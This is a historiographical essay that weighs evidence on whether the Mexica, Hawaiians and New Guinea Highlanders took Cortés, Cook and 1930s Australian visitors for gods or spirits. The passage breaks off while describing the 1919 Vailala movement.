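The strongest evidence for worship is what Moctezuma's envoys did on the coast. In Sahagún's Spanish version, which Lockhart translates in *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 05*, they kiss the ground before Cortés, address him as a god they have come to worship, and dress him in the ornaments they have brought. Three chapters later, Moctezuma sends captives in case the Spaniards want to drink their blood. The envoys sprinkle blood on the food, and the Spaniards spit, blink and shake their heads at the stench. The Nahua writers say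 that Moctezuma did this because he "took them for gods", and that people called the Black members of the expedition "soiled gods".

The Annals of Tlatelolco contain a shorter version. In the Spanish translation that León-Portilla (2013) reprints in *Una visión de conjunto*, Moctezuma's envoys make sacrifices in front of "the captain" and offer him blood in an "eagle" vessel. Cortés is furious and strikes the man holding it with his sword, and the welcoming party scatters. Martínez Baracs takes the offering as a sign that the envoys thought the Spaniards were gods. The argument is strong because offering human blood is worship by almost any definition, and the episode appears in what may be the oldest Nahua account of the conquest.

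The offering could also have been a test. The envoys brought the captives "in case", and the translation in Fitch's *The Conquest of Mexico* (2004) includes the aside "who knows if they wanted to drink their blood?" They also brought white tortillas, eggs, turkeys, more than a dozen kinds of fruit and root, and fodder for the horses. The Spaniards refused the bloody food and ate the rest. Moctezuma had also sent the costumes of different gods, and Townsend reads this as a way to see which ones the newcomers would welcome. Someone who tests strangers this way thinks they may be divine but isn't sure. Bassett's reading of the gifts suggests that Cortés was meant to take part in a ritual, perhaps as its victim.

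Or the story may have grown later. The chapter belongs to the half of Book Twelve that reads like a fable, and Sahagún's assistants, who wrote it, were poorly placed to know what Moctezuma believed. The Tlatelolco annals make the offering itself harder to dismiss, but they are not fully independent evidence, because most of the assistants also came from Tlatelolco. The annals also give no motive. Someone probably offered the Spaniards blood, but the reason is much less certain. The practice does not seem to have lasted. When Cortés reaches Tenochtitlan in the annals, his hosts give him turkeys, eggs, maize, tortillas, something to drink, fodder and firewood, which Townsend says they would have provided for any honoured guests.

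### Horse and rider

Motolinía was the only Spaniard in Mexico in the early 1520s who explicitly addressed how the Spaniards came to be called *teul*. He wrote that people in the first villages took a horse and its rider for a single creature. Within days they saw that "the man was a man and the horse a beast", so they needed separate words. They called the horse a deer. They called the man *teul*, the Spaniards' mispronunciation of *teotl*, because the Spaniards were by then introducing themselves that way. After the conquest Nahuas were told to say "Christians" instead, and Motolinía reports with scorn that some Spaniards complained.

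He was not there in 1519, so his account of the first villages is second-hand, but it suggests two reasons not to read too much into the name *teul*. People kept using it partly because the Spaniards liked it, and a name can outlast the belief behind it. Years after people in central Mexico had seen horses at close range, the Tlatelolco annalists still called them "deer" when recording the fodder their city had supplied, which doesn't mean they thought horses were deer.

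### War against the teteo

If the Mexica had believed the Spaniards were gods they could not fight, they should have submitted. Moctezuma had the coast watched from 1517, when the first Spanish ship appeared, and after Cortés landed he sent painters to record the number of men, "deer" (horses) and boats. He offered annual tribute if the Spaniards would turn back, and apparently tried at least twice to have them killed on the road. Townsend gives a political explanation for his decision to let them into the city, which looks like deference. Moctezuma knew by then that the Spaniards won battles on open ground. A bloody fight just outside the capital would have shown his subject towns, some of which were waiting to revolt, that the Mexica could no longer guarantee a quick victory. Gómara and Díaz, neither of whom was hostile to Cortés, gave similar reasons.

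The peace ended while Cortés was away on the coast. According to the Tlatelolco annals, the Spaniards he had left behind attacked unarmed singers and dancers at a festival and killed people in the temple courtyard for three hours. Cortés met no resistance when he returned, but the Mexica attacked the next day and later drove the Spaniards out by night, inflicting heavy losses.

The Mexica went on fighting when the Spaniards returned to besiege them. Lockhart's translation of *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 35* describes a battle in which they captured fifty-three Spaniards and four horses. They led the Spaniards to the altar first, followed by the captured Tlaxcalans and other native allies, and mounted the Spaniards' heads on a skull rack above those of the horses. They also took a Spanish banner and "thought nothing of it".

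Sacrifice alone doesn't show that the Mexica considered these men ordinary mortals, because they also sacrificed people who embodied gods. But in this chapter nobody dresses the captives as gods, and they are sacrificed in the same line as the Tlaxcalans. The historian Inga Clendinnen, whose work Townsend summarizes, argues that Mexica warriors respected the horses but held the Spaniards in contempt. She thinks the warriors didn't even want Spaniards as sacrifices and preferred to kill them as they killed criminals, with a blow to the back of the head. In her view, they sacrificed Spanish captives only to terrify other Spaniards who were close enough to watch. The sacrifice of fifty-three Spaniards before everyone else fits her claim about terror better than her claim that the Mexica didn't want to sacrifice them.

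The warriors also studied Spanish weapons. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen and learned to zigzag their canoes to spoil the gunners' aim. They sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had no ammunition for it. The Spaniards built a catapult, and Cortés believed that the sight of it had terrified the city. In Book Twelve, its stone drops almost straight down behind the marketplace, and the Spaniards jab their fingers in one another's faces.

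### Ships, steel and the Tlaxcalans

Townsend explains the conquest mainly by the Spaniards' technology, which included much more than guns. Mexica archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard could fire, but metal armour stopped most of their arrows, while crossbow bolts and bullets went through cotton armour. Three horses could turn a near defeat for the Spaniards into a rout of their opponents. The small warships that Spanish shipbuilders assembled on the lake around Tenochtitlan sank many canoes.

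She thinks ocean-going ships mattered most, because they kept bringing reinforcements. Seven ships arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. By the end of April 1521, Cortés had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers. Printing also helped, because it had spread news of the Americas in Europe for years and drew more men across the Atlantic. The artist Albrecht Dürer admired Mexican treasures on display in Brussels in July 1520, more than a year before Tenochtitlan fell.

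Several hundred Spaniards still could not have taken the city without thousands of native allies. The most important were the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica. They fought Cortés briefly before joining him. Cortés wrote that he burned more than ten of their villages, one with over three thousand houses, and that they made peace rather than see their homes destroyed and their women and children killed. Townsend accepts this as the decisive reason. The Tlaxcalans already had one powerful enemy and could not risk making another. The Spaniards later used the same method on other towns, attacking those that resisted and protecting those that joined them.

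Townsend explains a later change of sides in the same way. After the Mexica captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, many allies withdrew. The usual story is that they came back after the victory Mexica priests had promised within eight days failed to come. She points out that in Cortés's letter the allies return immediately after news of another ship carrying powder and crossbows. This is thin evidence, because the order of sentences in a letter doesn't establish a motive. Both explanations also depend on Cortés, whose letters she distrusts when they describe Moctezuma's submission. His account of the burned villages is easier to believe, because in it the Tlaxcalans give in to force rather than recognize a rightful king.

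Fernández-Armesto rejects the idea that the Spaniards won because they were better equipped, calling it part of the "conquistador-myth". Townsend, who argues the opposite, draws on Nahuatl sources as well as Spanish ones. Book Twelve repeatedly uses the Nahuatl word for metal or iron in listing the newcomers' swords, bows, shields and helmets. The Tlatelolco annalists say that their war leaders were dying from guns and iron bolts. So at least some Nahuas recognized a large gap in technology and described it as one.

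### How long an attribution could have lasted

There are few sources for the first years after the conquest, so Lockhart tried to infer what happened from later records. By the 1550s, Nahuatl documents, including lawsuits and church papers, show people living much as they had before the Spaniards came. They pursued the interests of their own towns and understood Spanish customs as versions of things they already knew. In a passage Townsend quotes, Lockhart finds it very unlikely that they spent twenty-five undocumented years in "wide-mouthed amazement" and then returned to normal life just as the records begin.

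Townsend adds some evidence from the friars' early years in Mexico. Motolinía recalled that for the first five years hardly anyone paid attention to the friars. When Cortés ordered noblemen to send their sons to the friars' school, many families sent servants instead, confident that the Spaniards wouldn't notice the difference.

This is good evidence against lasting awe, but neither the later lawsuits nor the conduct of the siege rules out a belief that lasted a few weeks in 1519. Martínez Baracs defends this possibility by pointing to the importance of religion and magical thinking in Nahuas' daily lives, and to the fright that horses, ships and cannon could have caused. The blood offered on the coast gives it some support, as does Motolinía's story of the first villages, although the mistake about horse and rider in that story lasted only days.

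## Captain Cook in Hawaii

Historians have better evidence for Cook's reception in Hawaii than for that of Cortés in Mexico, because several of Cook's officers wrote down what they saw within days. Cook first reached the islands at Kauai in January 1778 with two ships, the Resolution and the Discovery, and came back that November. He sailed off the island of Hawaii for more than six weeks before anchoring in Kealakekua Bay on 17 January 1779. Priests took him through ceremonies at the temple of Hikiau. When he walked about on shore, a priest went ahead announcing "Lono", which the British spelled "Orono" or "Erono", and the common people lay face down. He left on 4 February, but storm damage to a mast forced him back on the 11th. Someone then stole a boat. Hawaiians killed Cook on 14 February when he tried to take the island's king, Kalaniopu'u, hostage to get it back.

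Lono was one of the main Hawaiian *akua*, a word usually translated "god". He brought rain and made the land fertile. The anthropologists Marshall Sahlins of Chicago and Gananath Obeyesekere, a Sri Lankan who taught at Princeton, famously quarreled over whether Hawaiians took Cook for Lono. In *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, Borofsky (1997) went back through the voyage records to judge between them. *Current Anthropology* published the article with comments from both men.

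### Sahlins and the festival calendar

Sahlins starts from the Makahiki, a ritual season of about four months around the turn of the year, which he describes in *Captain Cook at Hawaii* (Sahlins 1989). At its height, priests carried an image of the god Lono clockwise around the island for 23 days. The image was a pole about sixteen feet long, with white cloth hung from a crosspiece. Each district gave it offerings, and while it travelled nobody could fight or, with few exceptions, go out to sea. When it returned, the king landed from the sea and parried spears that a warrior threw at him. By this ritual victory he took over the god's powers for human benefit. The priests then dismantled the image until the following year.

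Three Danish scholars, Bergendorff, Hasager and Henriques, argued in 1988 that no such festival existed in Cook's time and that Hawaiians educated by missionaries had made it up. Sahlins answered with a long list of earlier witnesses. One was the fur trader James Colnett, who in January 1788 sketched the image a priest had brought out to his ship. Borofsky thinks Sahlins provided so much evidence that the objection no longer stands.

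Matching the festival with Cook's voyage means converting dates from the Hawaiian lunar calendar, and Sahlins finds two plausible ways to align it with the European one. He prefers the later alignment, which puts Lono's circuit between 14 December and 4 January. Cook was sailing around the island in the same direction at the time, although Sahlins says he never claimed that the two moved in step. The ships reached Kealakekua, where Lono had his own priests, thirteen days after the circuit ended.

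This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sahlins chose the later calendar partly because it fit the events of the voyage better. He also allows that Hawaiians may have adjusted the festival to suit Cook, as they did for George Vancouver in 1794, which makes his calendar hard to disprove. His best evidence comes from some fifteen men on the two ships who recorded what they bought from canoes. None of them mentions fish between 26 November and 4 January. Then, near the island's southern point, Hawaiians sold them albacore, the one fish that the king and chiefs caught during Lono's circuit. The men who kept these records had no theory about the Makahiki to defend. But the missing fish show only that the festival was on. The people who broke the ban on going to sea may have done so because Lono had come, as a Hawaiian history of 1838 says, or because they wanted to trade.

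Sahlins then uses the calendar to explain Cook's death. By his reckoning, the last rites of the season fell on 2 and 3 February. The king and chiefs had been asking when the British would leave, and seemed pleased that it would be soon. Cook sailed on the 4th, when Lono was due to leave. When Cook returned a week later, he was, as Times Higher Education put it, "out of phase with the local ritual cycle". The king had already won his ritual victory and taken back the island, so a returning Lono looked like a rival for it. Sahlins wrote that the Hawaiians did not plan the killing, but that "structurally speaking" it was no accident either.

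### Obeyesekere's reply

In *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992), Obeyesekere doubted that Hawaiians had made Cook a god at all, and wrote that "the Europeans created him for them". He thought the Hawaiians received Cook as a chief and gave him the name Lono. A contributor to the *Pacific Studies* Book Review Forum notes that Obeyesekere was siding with an earlier scholar, Peter Buck, who thought the ceremony at Hikiau installed Cook as a high-ranking chief.

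Obeyesekere's argument rests on the claim that Hawaiians and Europeans share a "practical rationality", meaning that both weigh up problems by practical criteria. King Kalaniopu'u was at war with the neighbouring island of Maui, and Obeyesekere suggests that he treated Cook lavishly to get his military help. Herb Kawainui Kane, a Hawaiian artist who commented on Borofsky's article, finds this likely. The king had fought four disastrous campaigns on Maui, and word of British weapons had come from Kauai. Pacific chiefs often asked European captains to join their wars.

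Several details of Cook's reception fit a chief at least as well as a god. Commoners on Kauai had prostrated themselves before Cook, as they did before their own high chief. At Kealakekua an important man named Omeeah was also called Lono and received the same honours. James King, a lieutenant on the Resolution, recorded that "Lono" sometimes meant an invisible being in the heavens and sometimes a person of great rank.

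Obeyesekere also has evidence that European travellers expected to be taken for gods. He cites the historian William Hamlin, who found that almost every Renaissance explorer claimed to have been taken for one. Francis Drake made this claim about the Miwok in California, whose language he did not know. One of Cook's sailors, Heinrich Zimmermann, wrote that Hawaiians had made an idol of Cook and given it white feathers because he was white. Obeyesekere thinks Zimmermann had seen an ordinary image of Lono, whose colour was already white. He adds that people in Sri Lanka addressed kings and high chiefs as *deviyo*, "god", and treated a Portuguese captain-general in the same way.

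Obeyesekere distrusts the Hawaiian histories written from the 1830s on, because missionaries supervised much of the writing and condemned Cook for letting people worship him. Sahlins replies that the story predates the missionaries' arrival in 1820. A few days after Cook's death, two priests smuggled part of his body out to the Resolution. They asked when Lono would come back and what he would do to them. William Bligh, the ship's master, called this one of Lieutenant James King's absurdities, but two other men on the voyage confirm King's account. In 1791 Hawaiians told Colnett that Cook had caused two volcanic eruptions in his anger. By 1806 a visitor had heard that Hawaiians carried Cook's bones in a procession every year.

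These reports show that Hawaiians worshipped Cook after he died. They are weaker evidence of what people thought of him while he was alive, because Polynesians could make an akua of a powerful man after his death. The priests' question is harder for Obeyesekere to explain, because they asked it so soon after Cook's death and assumed that Lono would return. Kane objects that nobody in 1778 was waiting for Lono, because in the fullest version of the legend he was a king who sailed away, recovered his sanity and came home centuries earlier. This objection would be stronger if Sahlins relied only on the legend, but he also relies on the festival, with which Lono came back every year.

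Sahlins gave his full answer in *How "Natives" Think* (1995), which went through Obeyesekere's book point by point. His larger complaint was that Obeyesekere, while claiming to defend Hawaiians, had replaced their ideas with Western common sense. Sahlins argued that if every Hawaiian who said Cook was Lono was repeating a European's words, then Hawaiians had no part in their own history. Ian Hacking took Sahlins's side in *Aloha, aloha*, a review in the London Review of Books, but called Obeyesekere's book "an angry and powerful attack". The philosopher Steven Lukes took the title of his essay *Different cultures different rationalities* (2000) from Sahlins's phrase for his own position, and used the quarrel to reopen Peter Winch's questions about how far outsiders can judge another society's beliefs.

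### The ceremony at Hikiau

Both sides rely on what happened at Hikiau on the day Cook landed, which King witnessed and described in his journal. The priests seated Cook between two wooden images. Koah, a former warrior who was now a priest, held up one of Cook's arms and had King hold up the other. A procession brought a baked hog, breadfruit, sweet potatoes, a pudding and coconuts. Its leader chanted in shorter and shorter phrases until the crowd answered with the single word "Erono". He then chewed some coconut, wrapped it in cloth and rubbed it on Cook's face, head, hands, arms and shoulders. Then they fed Cook pork, which he could not swallow because he remembered that Koah had handled a rotten pig earlier. Koah chewed the pork for him as a courtesy, but Cook still could not swallow it.

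Sahlins prints this passage beside two Hawaiian descriptions of the *hanaipu*, the ceremony in which a king or chief fed the image of Lono on its way around the island. One is by Kelou Kamakau, a man from the same bay who was born about 1773 and never attended the mission school. In these accounts, as in the passage, people call out to Lono, anoint the image with chewed coconut wrapped in a bundle, and put pork and pudding into the mouth of the man who carries it. With his arms held out, Cook had the shape of the image, a pole with a crosspiece. So many details are unlikely to match by chance.

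Obeyesekere reads the same ceremony as making a powerful stranger into a Hawaiian chief and giving him a chief's name. King wrote in his journal that the priest also rubbed coconut on him and on William Bayly, the expedition's astronomer. This supports Obeyesekere's reading, since nobody thinks the Hawaiians took Bayly for Lono. Sahlins could reply that King was holding up the "image" and so shared in its treatment, as a bearer would, but that doesn't explain why Bayly was treated the same way.

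Valerio Valeri, an anthropologist who studied Hawaiian sacrifice, takes a position between them. He suggests that the priests improvised, joining a rite for Lono to one for Ku, the god of war and politics. In his view, Cook's identity was not yet settled, and the ceremony was an attempt to settle it to the Hawaiians' advantage. This explains why the ceremony matched the *hanaipu* even if not everyone at the temple already believed Lono had arrived. It also gives the priests a practical motive, which Obeyesekere would welcome.

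### Borofsky's assessment

Borofsky thinks Obeyesekere and Sahlins were partly arguing about different things. Obeyesekere wanted to raise doubts about the sources, while Sahlins wanted to establish what had happened, and Sahlins knew the material better. Borofsky finds that Obeyesekere quoted selectively and misrepresented Sahlins. Obeyesekere also dismissed Rickman, one of Cook's officers, as unreliable and then relied on him a few pages later. In most of the 29 reviews Borofsky read, the reviewers had praised Obeyesekere's book without noticing these problems.

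His main objection is that if Cook's divinity was a European myth, the British should have reported it elsewhere in Polynesia, but they never did. Obeyesekere replies that only Hawaiians prostrated themselves and only Hawaiians called Cook Lono. This is reasonable, but he thereby concedes that the story needed Hawaiian behavior to start it. He also fairly complains that Borofsky relies heavily on Sahlins and Valeri to show that they are right.

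Like Griffiths, Borofsky doubts that "chief" and "god" were mutually exclusive, because Hawaiians thought some chiefs had divine qualities. Kane adds that an akua was a being of immense power within nature, either an invisible spirit or a living person, and concludes that Hawaiians could not have seen Cook as a "god" in the Western sense.

Borofsky's most useful suggestion is that different groups of Hawaiians saw Cook differently. The priests of Lono at Kealakekua fed the British without asking for payment, told people to prostrate themselves before Cook, and took a risk to return part of his body. The warrior chiefs, according to the official account of the voyage, were "sufficiently attentive to their own interests", and Kane notes that chiefs did not prostrate themselves before Cook. During the Makahiki the priests of Lono were probably at their most influential, and others accepted their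 view of him. By the time Cook came back, the season was over and Hawaiians could dispute his status. The two groups overlapped, since Koah, who led the ceremony at Hikiau, was the king's man and the priests of Lono detested him. Still, the difference between them explains why some people mourned Cook and others killed him, which is hard to explain if they all believed the same thing about him.

### What made Cook Lono, and what followed

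In Sahlins's account, Cook became a god because he arrived during Lono's festival, sailed in the direction Lono travelled and stopped where Lono had his priests. The ships also counted as evidence, but according to the 1838 history people saw them as a floating temple. According to Sahlins, Bergendorff and his colleagues argue that Cook may have been called Lono because his cannon sounded like the god's thunder, but that the name was a metaphor and Hawaiians did not take him for the god. Obeyesekere and Kane see British weapons as something a king might want to borrow.

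Cook took the same kind of ships and guns to other Polynesian islands. Both sides agree that the British never reported being taken for gods there, although Borofsky thinks some islanders may have seen them that way. According to the sailor William Mariner, Tongans treated Cook as a friend while planning to kill him. If unexplained technology were enough to make people take a man for a god, Cook's reception should have varied less.

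If Sahlins is right, the case includes all three parts of the popular claim. Hawaiians called Cook a god, gave him offerings, and in many cases deferred to him because they saw him as a god. The worship continued for forty years after his death, until the chiefs abolished the old religion in 1819. But the deference was uneven and short. The chiefs bargained with him, and Sahlins argues that being Lono made Cook dangerous to the king when he came back.

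If Obeyesekere is right, Hawaiians regarded the living Cook as a chief, not a god. The offerings at Hikiau were part of making him a chief, and commoners prostrated themselves before him because they owed this to anyone of that rank. On this account, Hawaiians worshipped him only after his death.

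## What New Guinea Highlanders remembered of their first white visitors

Researchers could still question people who had been present when white men first reached the New Guinea Highlands in the 1930s, which was impossible with the Hawaiians who met Cook. The visitors had also kept diaries and taken photographs, and Australian Screen's *First Contact* mentions two hours of surviving film. Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson made a documentary about these meetings. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Reckoning*, Connolly told friends that they had "the Aztecs on Cortez" as well as Cortés on the Aztecs.

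*First Contact* (1983), a film by Connolly and Anderson, is mostly about Michael Leahy, an Australian gold prospector. In 1930 he crossed New Guinea with Michael Dwyer and fifteen carriers, and in 1933 he went west to Mount Hagen with his brother Dan and a government officer, Jim Taylor. Connolly and Anderson spent months retracing his route about fifty years later. Their film combines Leahy's footage with interviews with highlanders and the two surviving Leahy brothers. According to Danny Reviews' *First Contact*, their 1987 book of the same name also draws on interviews with carriers from the coast.

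Their interviews can be checked against an earlier set in *An Epic Journey* (Willis, 1969), which names fourteen men who told Willis in December 1968 what they remembered of the 1930 crossing. The men were from the Kamano, Yagaria and Mikaru peoples along the route. For some Kamano, it wasn't strictly a first contact, because two Lutheran missionaries had come through before. These Kamano distinguished the two parties in Pidgin as the "masters" who had no dog and the ones who had a very big dog.

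### Ghosts, ancestors and a vengeful giant

In the film, an old man says that people took the white men for ancestors from the place of the dead. They believed that their own dead went far away, turned white and came back as spirits. Book Excerptise's *Points Unknown* reprints passages from the book that describe highlanders who thought they recognized a particular father, brother or son. Others thought the strangers came from the sky. World Rainforest Movement's *First Contact in Papua New Guinea* quotes Gopu Ataiamelahu, from a village near Goroka, who remembered wondering whether these people from the heavens had come to kill everyone.

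The Kamano disagreed about who Leahy and Dwyer were. Willis heard that people had many theories, including that the men were spirits, ancestors or beings from the sky. One reason to think they were ancestors was that they had come from the direction of the Markham River, and the Kamano land of the dead lay beyond it.

The Yagaria decided that the visitors were ancestors. So many people had died that the land of the dead must be getting crowded, they reasoned, so some of the dead had presumably come back for their old houses, which annoyed the people living on the land. The visitors also smiled and shook hands, which total strangers would not do, so they must already know everyone. The Yagaria were convinced when Dwyer took out his false teeth, because teeth drop out of a dead man's skull but not out of a living mouth.

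The Mikaru expected something much worse, because they feared that Souw would return to punish them. In their creation story, Souw was an immortal white-skinned giant who renewed himself by shedding his skin like a snake. A group of Mikaru had once shamed him by catching him having sex with his daughter. Rumours of two big white-skinned men with enormous dogs reached the Mikaru before the party did. The men wore clothes, which came off like a snake's skin. Many Mikaru fled into the bush. After the party left, the Mikaru agreed that it was heading for the horizon to cut down the trees that held up the sky.

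Technology contributed to these beliefs but was rarely the main cause. The Mikaru were frightened before they saw a steel axe, although the axes then made it easier to imagine someone felling the trees under the sky. The Yagaria based their reasoning on the visitors' skin, manners and teeth as well as their equipment. The Kamano wanted steel because it cut wood well.

Hardly anyone in these interviews speaks of gods, unless Souw counts as one. A missionary who travelled through the Wahgi valley to Mount Hagen did use the word, in a letter that a newspaper printed in January 1935. In Papers Past's *Stone Age Natives*, he writes that some people gave his party a good handshake, "thinking that we were white gods", while others took them for ghosts or evil spirits. What highlanders said later agrees with his report of ghosts or spirits. He bases the claim about gods on the handshake and does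 not explain how he learned what those people were thinking.

### Teeth, clothes and latrines

People tested these ideas by watching whether the strangers ate, drank, slept and defecated. Kirupano Eza'e of Seigu recalled that the visitors' trousers made people doubt the last, because men wrapped up so neatly seemed unlikely to have any waste in them. The party used a screened latrine pit, so somebody hid and watched. After the white men had left, many men went to look. They concluded that the visitors' skin might be different, "but their shit smells bad like ours".

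The Kamano had told Willis much the same thing fifteen years before the film came out. Crowds searched the party's abandoned campsites and studied the food scraps, papers and empty tins. The most convincing clue that the visitors were not spirits was their faeces, which were just like the Kamano's own.

The strangers' clothes also led people to guess about their bodies. Gasowe, from a village in the Asaro valley, said people thought the men were hiding a huge penis, so long that they wrapped it around their waists. Local myths already described men like that. Some highland women soon learned otherwise through sexual relationships with the visitors. According to the National Film and Sound Archive's *First Contact*, women in the film recall their relationships with the Leahys with humour and without blame, although Michael Leahy left the women to raise his children alone. Such relationships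 would have made it hard to keep thinking of the men as ghosts, but people's lives with the visitors had changed in many other ways by then, so it's difficult to say how much this mattered.

The first belief lasted much longer in some groups than in others. Some Kamano never held it. Komunto, an old seer in the village of Beiyanofi, told his neighbours that the white men were ordinary men and that many more would follow. Other Kamano changed their minds after inspecting the campsites. The Yagaria kept believing for some years, until a white woman came into their area. Among the Mikaru, the fear faded only as time passed and the sky did not fall.

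The belief may have lasted partly because the visit was short. If a village had not decided what Leahy and Dwyer were before they left, it had little new evidence until the next white person arrived. The Yagaria case is therefore weaker evidence of deep conviction than "some years" suggests, but it does show that such a belief can last longer than a few days, unlike the confusion of horse and rider in Mexico.

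### The patrol of 1935

*Like People You See in a Dream* (1991), edited by Schieffelin and Robert Crittenden, is the best-known study of a single patrol. It follows Jack Hides and Jim O'Malley, patrol officers whom the Papuan administration sent out in January 1935, through the country of six peoples between the Strickland and Purari rivers. World Rainforest Movement's account of the patrol includes memories from people along the route. The officers carried food for one month but were away for more than five, so they depended on villagers who mostly wanted to avoid them.

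The Etoro were the first to meet the patrol, which stepped out of the forest in front of one community. An elder recalled that the strangers' clothes made them look like people in a dream, so they must be spirit people who had come into plain sight. The officers offered gifts to show goodwill. The Etoro believed that accepting a gift from spirits meant owing them something, and that this debt would join two worlds that had to be kept apart, or everybody would die. The more the officers pressed their gifts, the more alarmed the Etoro became. Then someone in the patrol shot an Etoro man dead in a confused encounter, which confirmed what the others already thought.

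Farther on, people put up signs forbidding the patrol to pass. The patrol ignored them and gave beads to an old woman, who took them back to her relatives in the forest. The relatives were horrified. When they returned to their houses, they found cloth, axes and machetes hanging from the rafters, and left them there. A visitor from a nearby village asked why nobody had taken the goods down, and they said the things might have come from the time when the world began.

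These communities took the visitors for spirits, or feared they might be, and for that reason would not touch steel axes, which is almost the opposite of what the popular claim would predict. The Yagaria also took their visitors for spirits, but thought they were dead relatives, so they assumed the knives were presents from the dead. We can infer little about what people did next from their calling the newcomers spirits unless we also know how they thought spirits should be treated.

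The patrol was short of food when it met the Wola, and fighting broke out in a narrow defile. Rifle and revolver fire killed or wounded more than fourteen people. Police from the coast then broke into a house where women and children were hiding, took the pigs and fired inside. Tensgay, a woman wounded there, remembered terror and dizziness and said they "didn't think anything". Leda, another Wola witness, spent three days fetching water for a dying cousin. Neither witness talked about what sort of beings the attackers were.

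### Rites, offerings and obedience

In the testimony quoted from Connolly and Anderson's work and from the 1935 patrol, nobody prays to the visitors or makes them an offering. Willis's account of the Mikaru comes closest to describing worship. Ebinugiai, who was ten to twelve years old in 1930, told him that people gave Leahy and Dwyer pigs and vegetables to appease them, and were surprised to get knives and axes in return. Willis concludes that the Mikaru would have obeyed any wish of the white men. The Mikaru also kept the wood chips from demonstrations of the axes, which Willis calls relics.

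This is a real case of both worship and deference, driven by fear that the visitors were Souw, though the evidence rests heavily on what a boy remembered. The obedience also had limits. Mikaru guides took the party as far as the Pio River, where their country ended, and left it on the bank. Then they hid in the jungle for a week to watch the white men try to cross.

The anthropologist Ronald Berndt, whom Willis quotes, wrote that rumours of the white men's coming also led the Kamano to perform "propitiatory and protective rites", which were meant to win the spirits' favour or to keep people safe from them. He thought the emphasis was on getting wealth and using it to gain prestige. The rites to win favour arguably count as worship, although people directed them at visitors they had only heard about.

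The one rite that Willis describes in detail was protective. Many Kamano thought that anyone who looked at the white men would die. They rubbed the visitors' skin with a piece of fern or leaf, then cooked the piece with pork or soup and ate it, after which they felt safe. Leahy and Dwyer recorded the rubbing in their diaries but mistook the reason for it. They believed that people were trying to rub off white paint to see what was underneath.

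A Kamano could also call someone a spirit without feeling obliged to leave him alone. Berndt found that they thought ghosts and ogres were almost as vulnerable as humans. In the village of Taru, a quarrelsome man called Nuguruhente saw nothing extraordinary in the visitors and wanted to kill them for their knives and tomahawks. His neighbours stopped him because they had watched one of the white men shoot a tree in half. He instead stole a tomahawk by sitting on it and edging backwards out of the camp with it underneath him.

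People around Mount Hagen showed the same mix of ignorance and boldness in 1933. Ndika Nikints remembered them shouting war cries, snatching goods from the carriers and saying they wanted to take everything from the white men. Taylor fired, and three men died. Ndika could not explain the gun and thought lightning was eating people up.

Highlanders did come to obey white men for many years. Near the end of the film, the old man says that every man used to be his own boss, but after the white man came, "When they told us to work, we worked." He gives no religious reason, and the white men's violence was an obvious other reason. Pool's *First Contact*, a review of the book, reports that the Leahys and their carriers killed at least forty-one New Guineans. Dan Leahy says in the film that his party would otherwise have been killed.

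It is harder to tell whether the people who obeyed still felt any religious awe. Schieffelin complains in *Early Contact as Drama and Manipulation in the Southern Highlands* (1995) that accounts of the years just after first contact in Papua are usually Australian colonial history with "little sense of Papuan experience".

### How far the memories can be trusted

In *First Contact*, mindstalk (2016) points out that most of the highlanders in the book had been children or teenagers at the time. They could remember running away from a man who took out his teeth, but they had not decided whether to feed the strangers or fight them. The testimony of the Nahua informants of the 1550s had the same weakness. Willis's witnesses were also all men.

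The interviews shaped the memories as well. For *First Contact*, the filmmakers showed highlanders the footage from 1933, and *Watching first contact* (2010) treats the highlanders' responses as a further performance, prompted by the camera and the questions. Fifty years later, people recalled the events with some amusement, and storytellers tend to repeat stories that get a laugh, such as the one about the latrine.

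The visitors' diaries sometimes contradict the highlanders' memories. The Yagaria told Willis that they had felt only affection for the visitors and were glad to carry their packs. Leahy wrote on 8 June 1930 that he struggled to get any food from them. The next day, according to Dwyer, a large party did nearly everything short of shooting to stop the visitors, while old men made speeches and cried. The old men could have been crying over relatives they thought had returned, but the Yagaria seem to have remembered the welcome and left out the attempt to stop the visitors.

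People probably also embellished Komunto's story in hindsight. Besides foretelling more white men, he is supposed to have promised that they would bring gigantic flying foxes, which his village recognized some years later as aeroplanes. Like the omens in Mexico, the story credits a local seer with knowing what was coming.

The influence of Christian teaching is harder to separate from these memories. Missionaries had worked in the Highlands for decades by the time of the interviews, and "men from heaven" may reflect years of sermons. It could equally be a translator's phrase for beings from the sky, whom the Kamano also mentioned in 1968. The Yagaria's crowded land of the dead and the Mikaru's skin-shedding giant seem less Christian in origin.

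The way people changed their minds is better supported. Men from different language groups told Willis in 1968, and Connolly and Anderson in the 1980s, about Dwyer's false teeth and inspecting the visitors' excrement. These accounts may not be independent, since Connolly and Anderson may have read Willis and asked about both, and good stories travel between valleys. But Dwyer did have false teeth and used them to scatter crowds, and neither story makes its tellers look especially pious or wise, which makes invention less likely.

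## Colonial reports and the origin of the term "cargo cult"

Many Highlanders stopped taking white men for spirits or ancestors once they had examined them closely. People on the Gulf of Papua had lived under colonial rule for a generation when the Vailala movement began in 1919, yet its followers expected their dead relatives to come back white and often mistook white men for them. Nearly all the evidence about the movement comes from two government employees: G. H. Murray, the acting magistrate of the district, and the anthropologist Williams, who arrived three years later.

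### The Vailala movement

Murray heard of the movement from a visitor on the evening of 9 September 1919. *Plato and the Vailala Madness* (Lienhardt 1997) quotes his report, dated the next day. Villagers were saying that the spirits of their ancestors had appeared and told them that all flour, rice, tobacco and other trade goods belonged to the people of New Guinea, and that the white men had no right to these goods and would soon have to leave. People were building platforms and loading them with presents for the ship that would bring back the dead and their cargo. Self-appointed "bosses" made others fall in, drill and salute.

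Kohn's *A Text in Its Context* lists what Williams added in 1923, when the movement was past its peak. People expected the steamer to carry calico, axes and knives as well, and early on some expected rifles to overthrow the whites. Villagers laid out elaborate feasts for the dead. They built houses that they called "offices" and put up flagpoles, and believed they could receive the ancestors' messages there. According to Lindstrom, the tables with flowers were for miming Australian tea parties.

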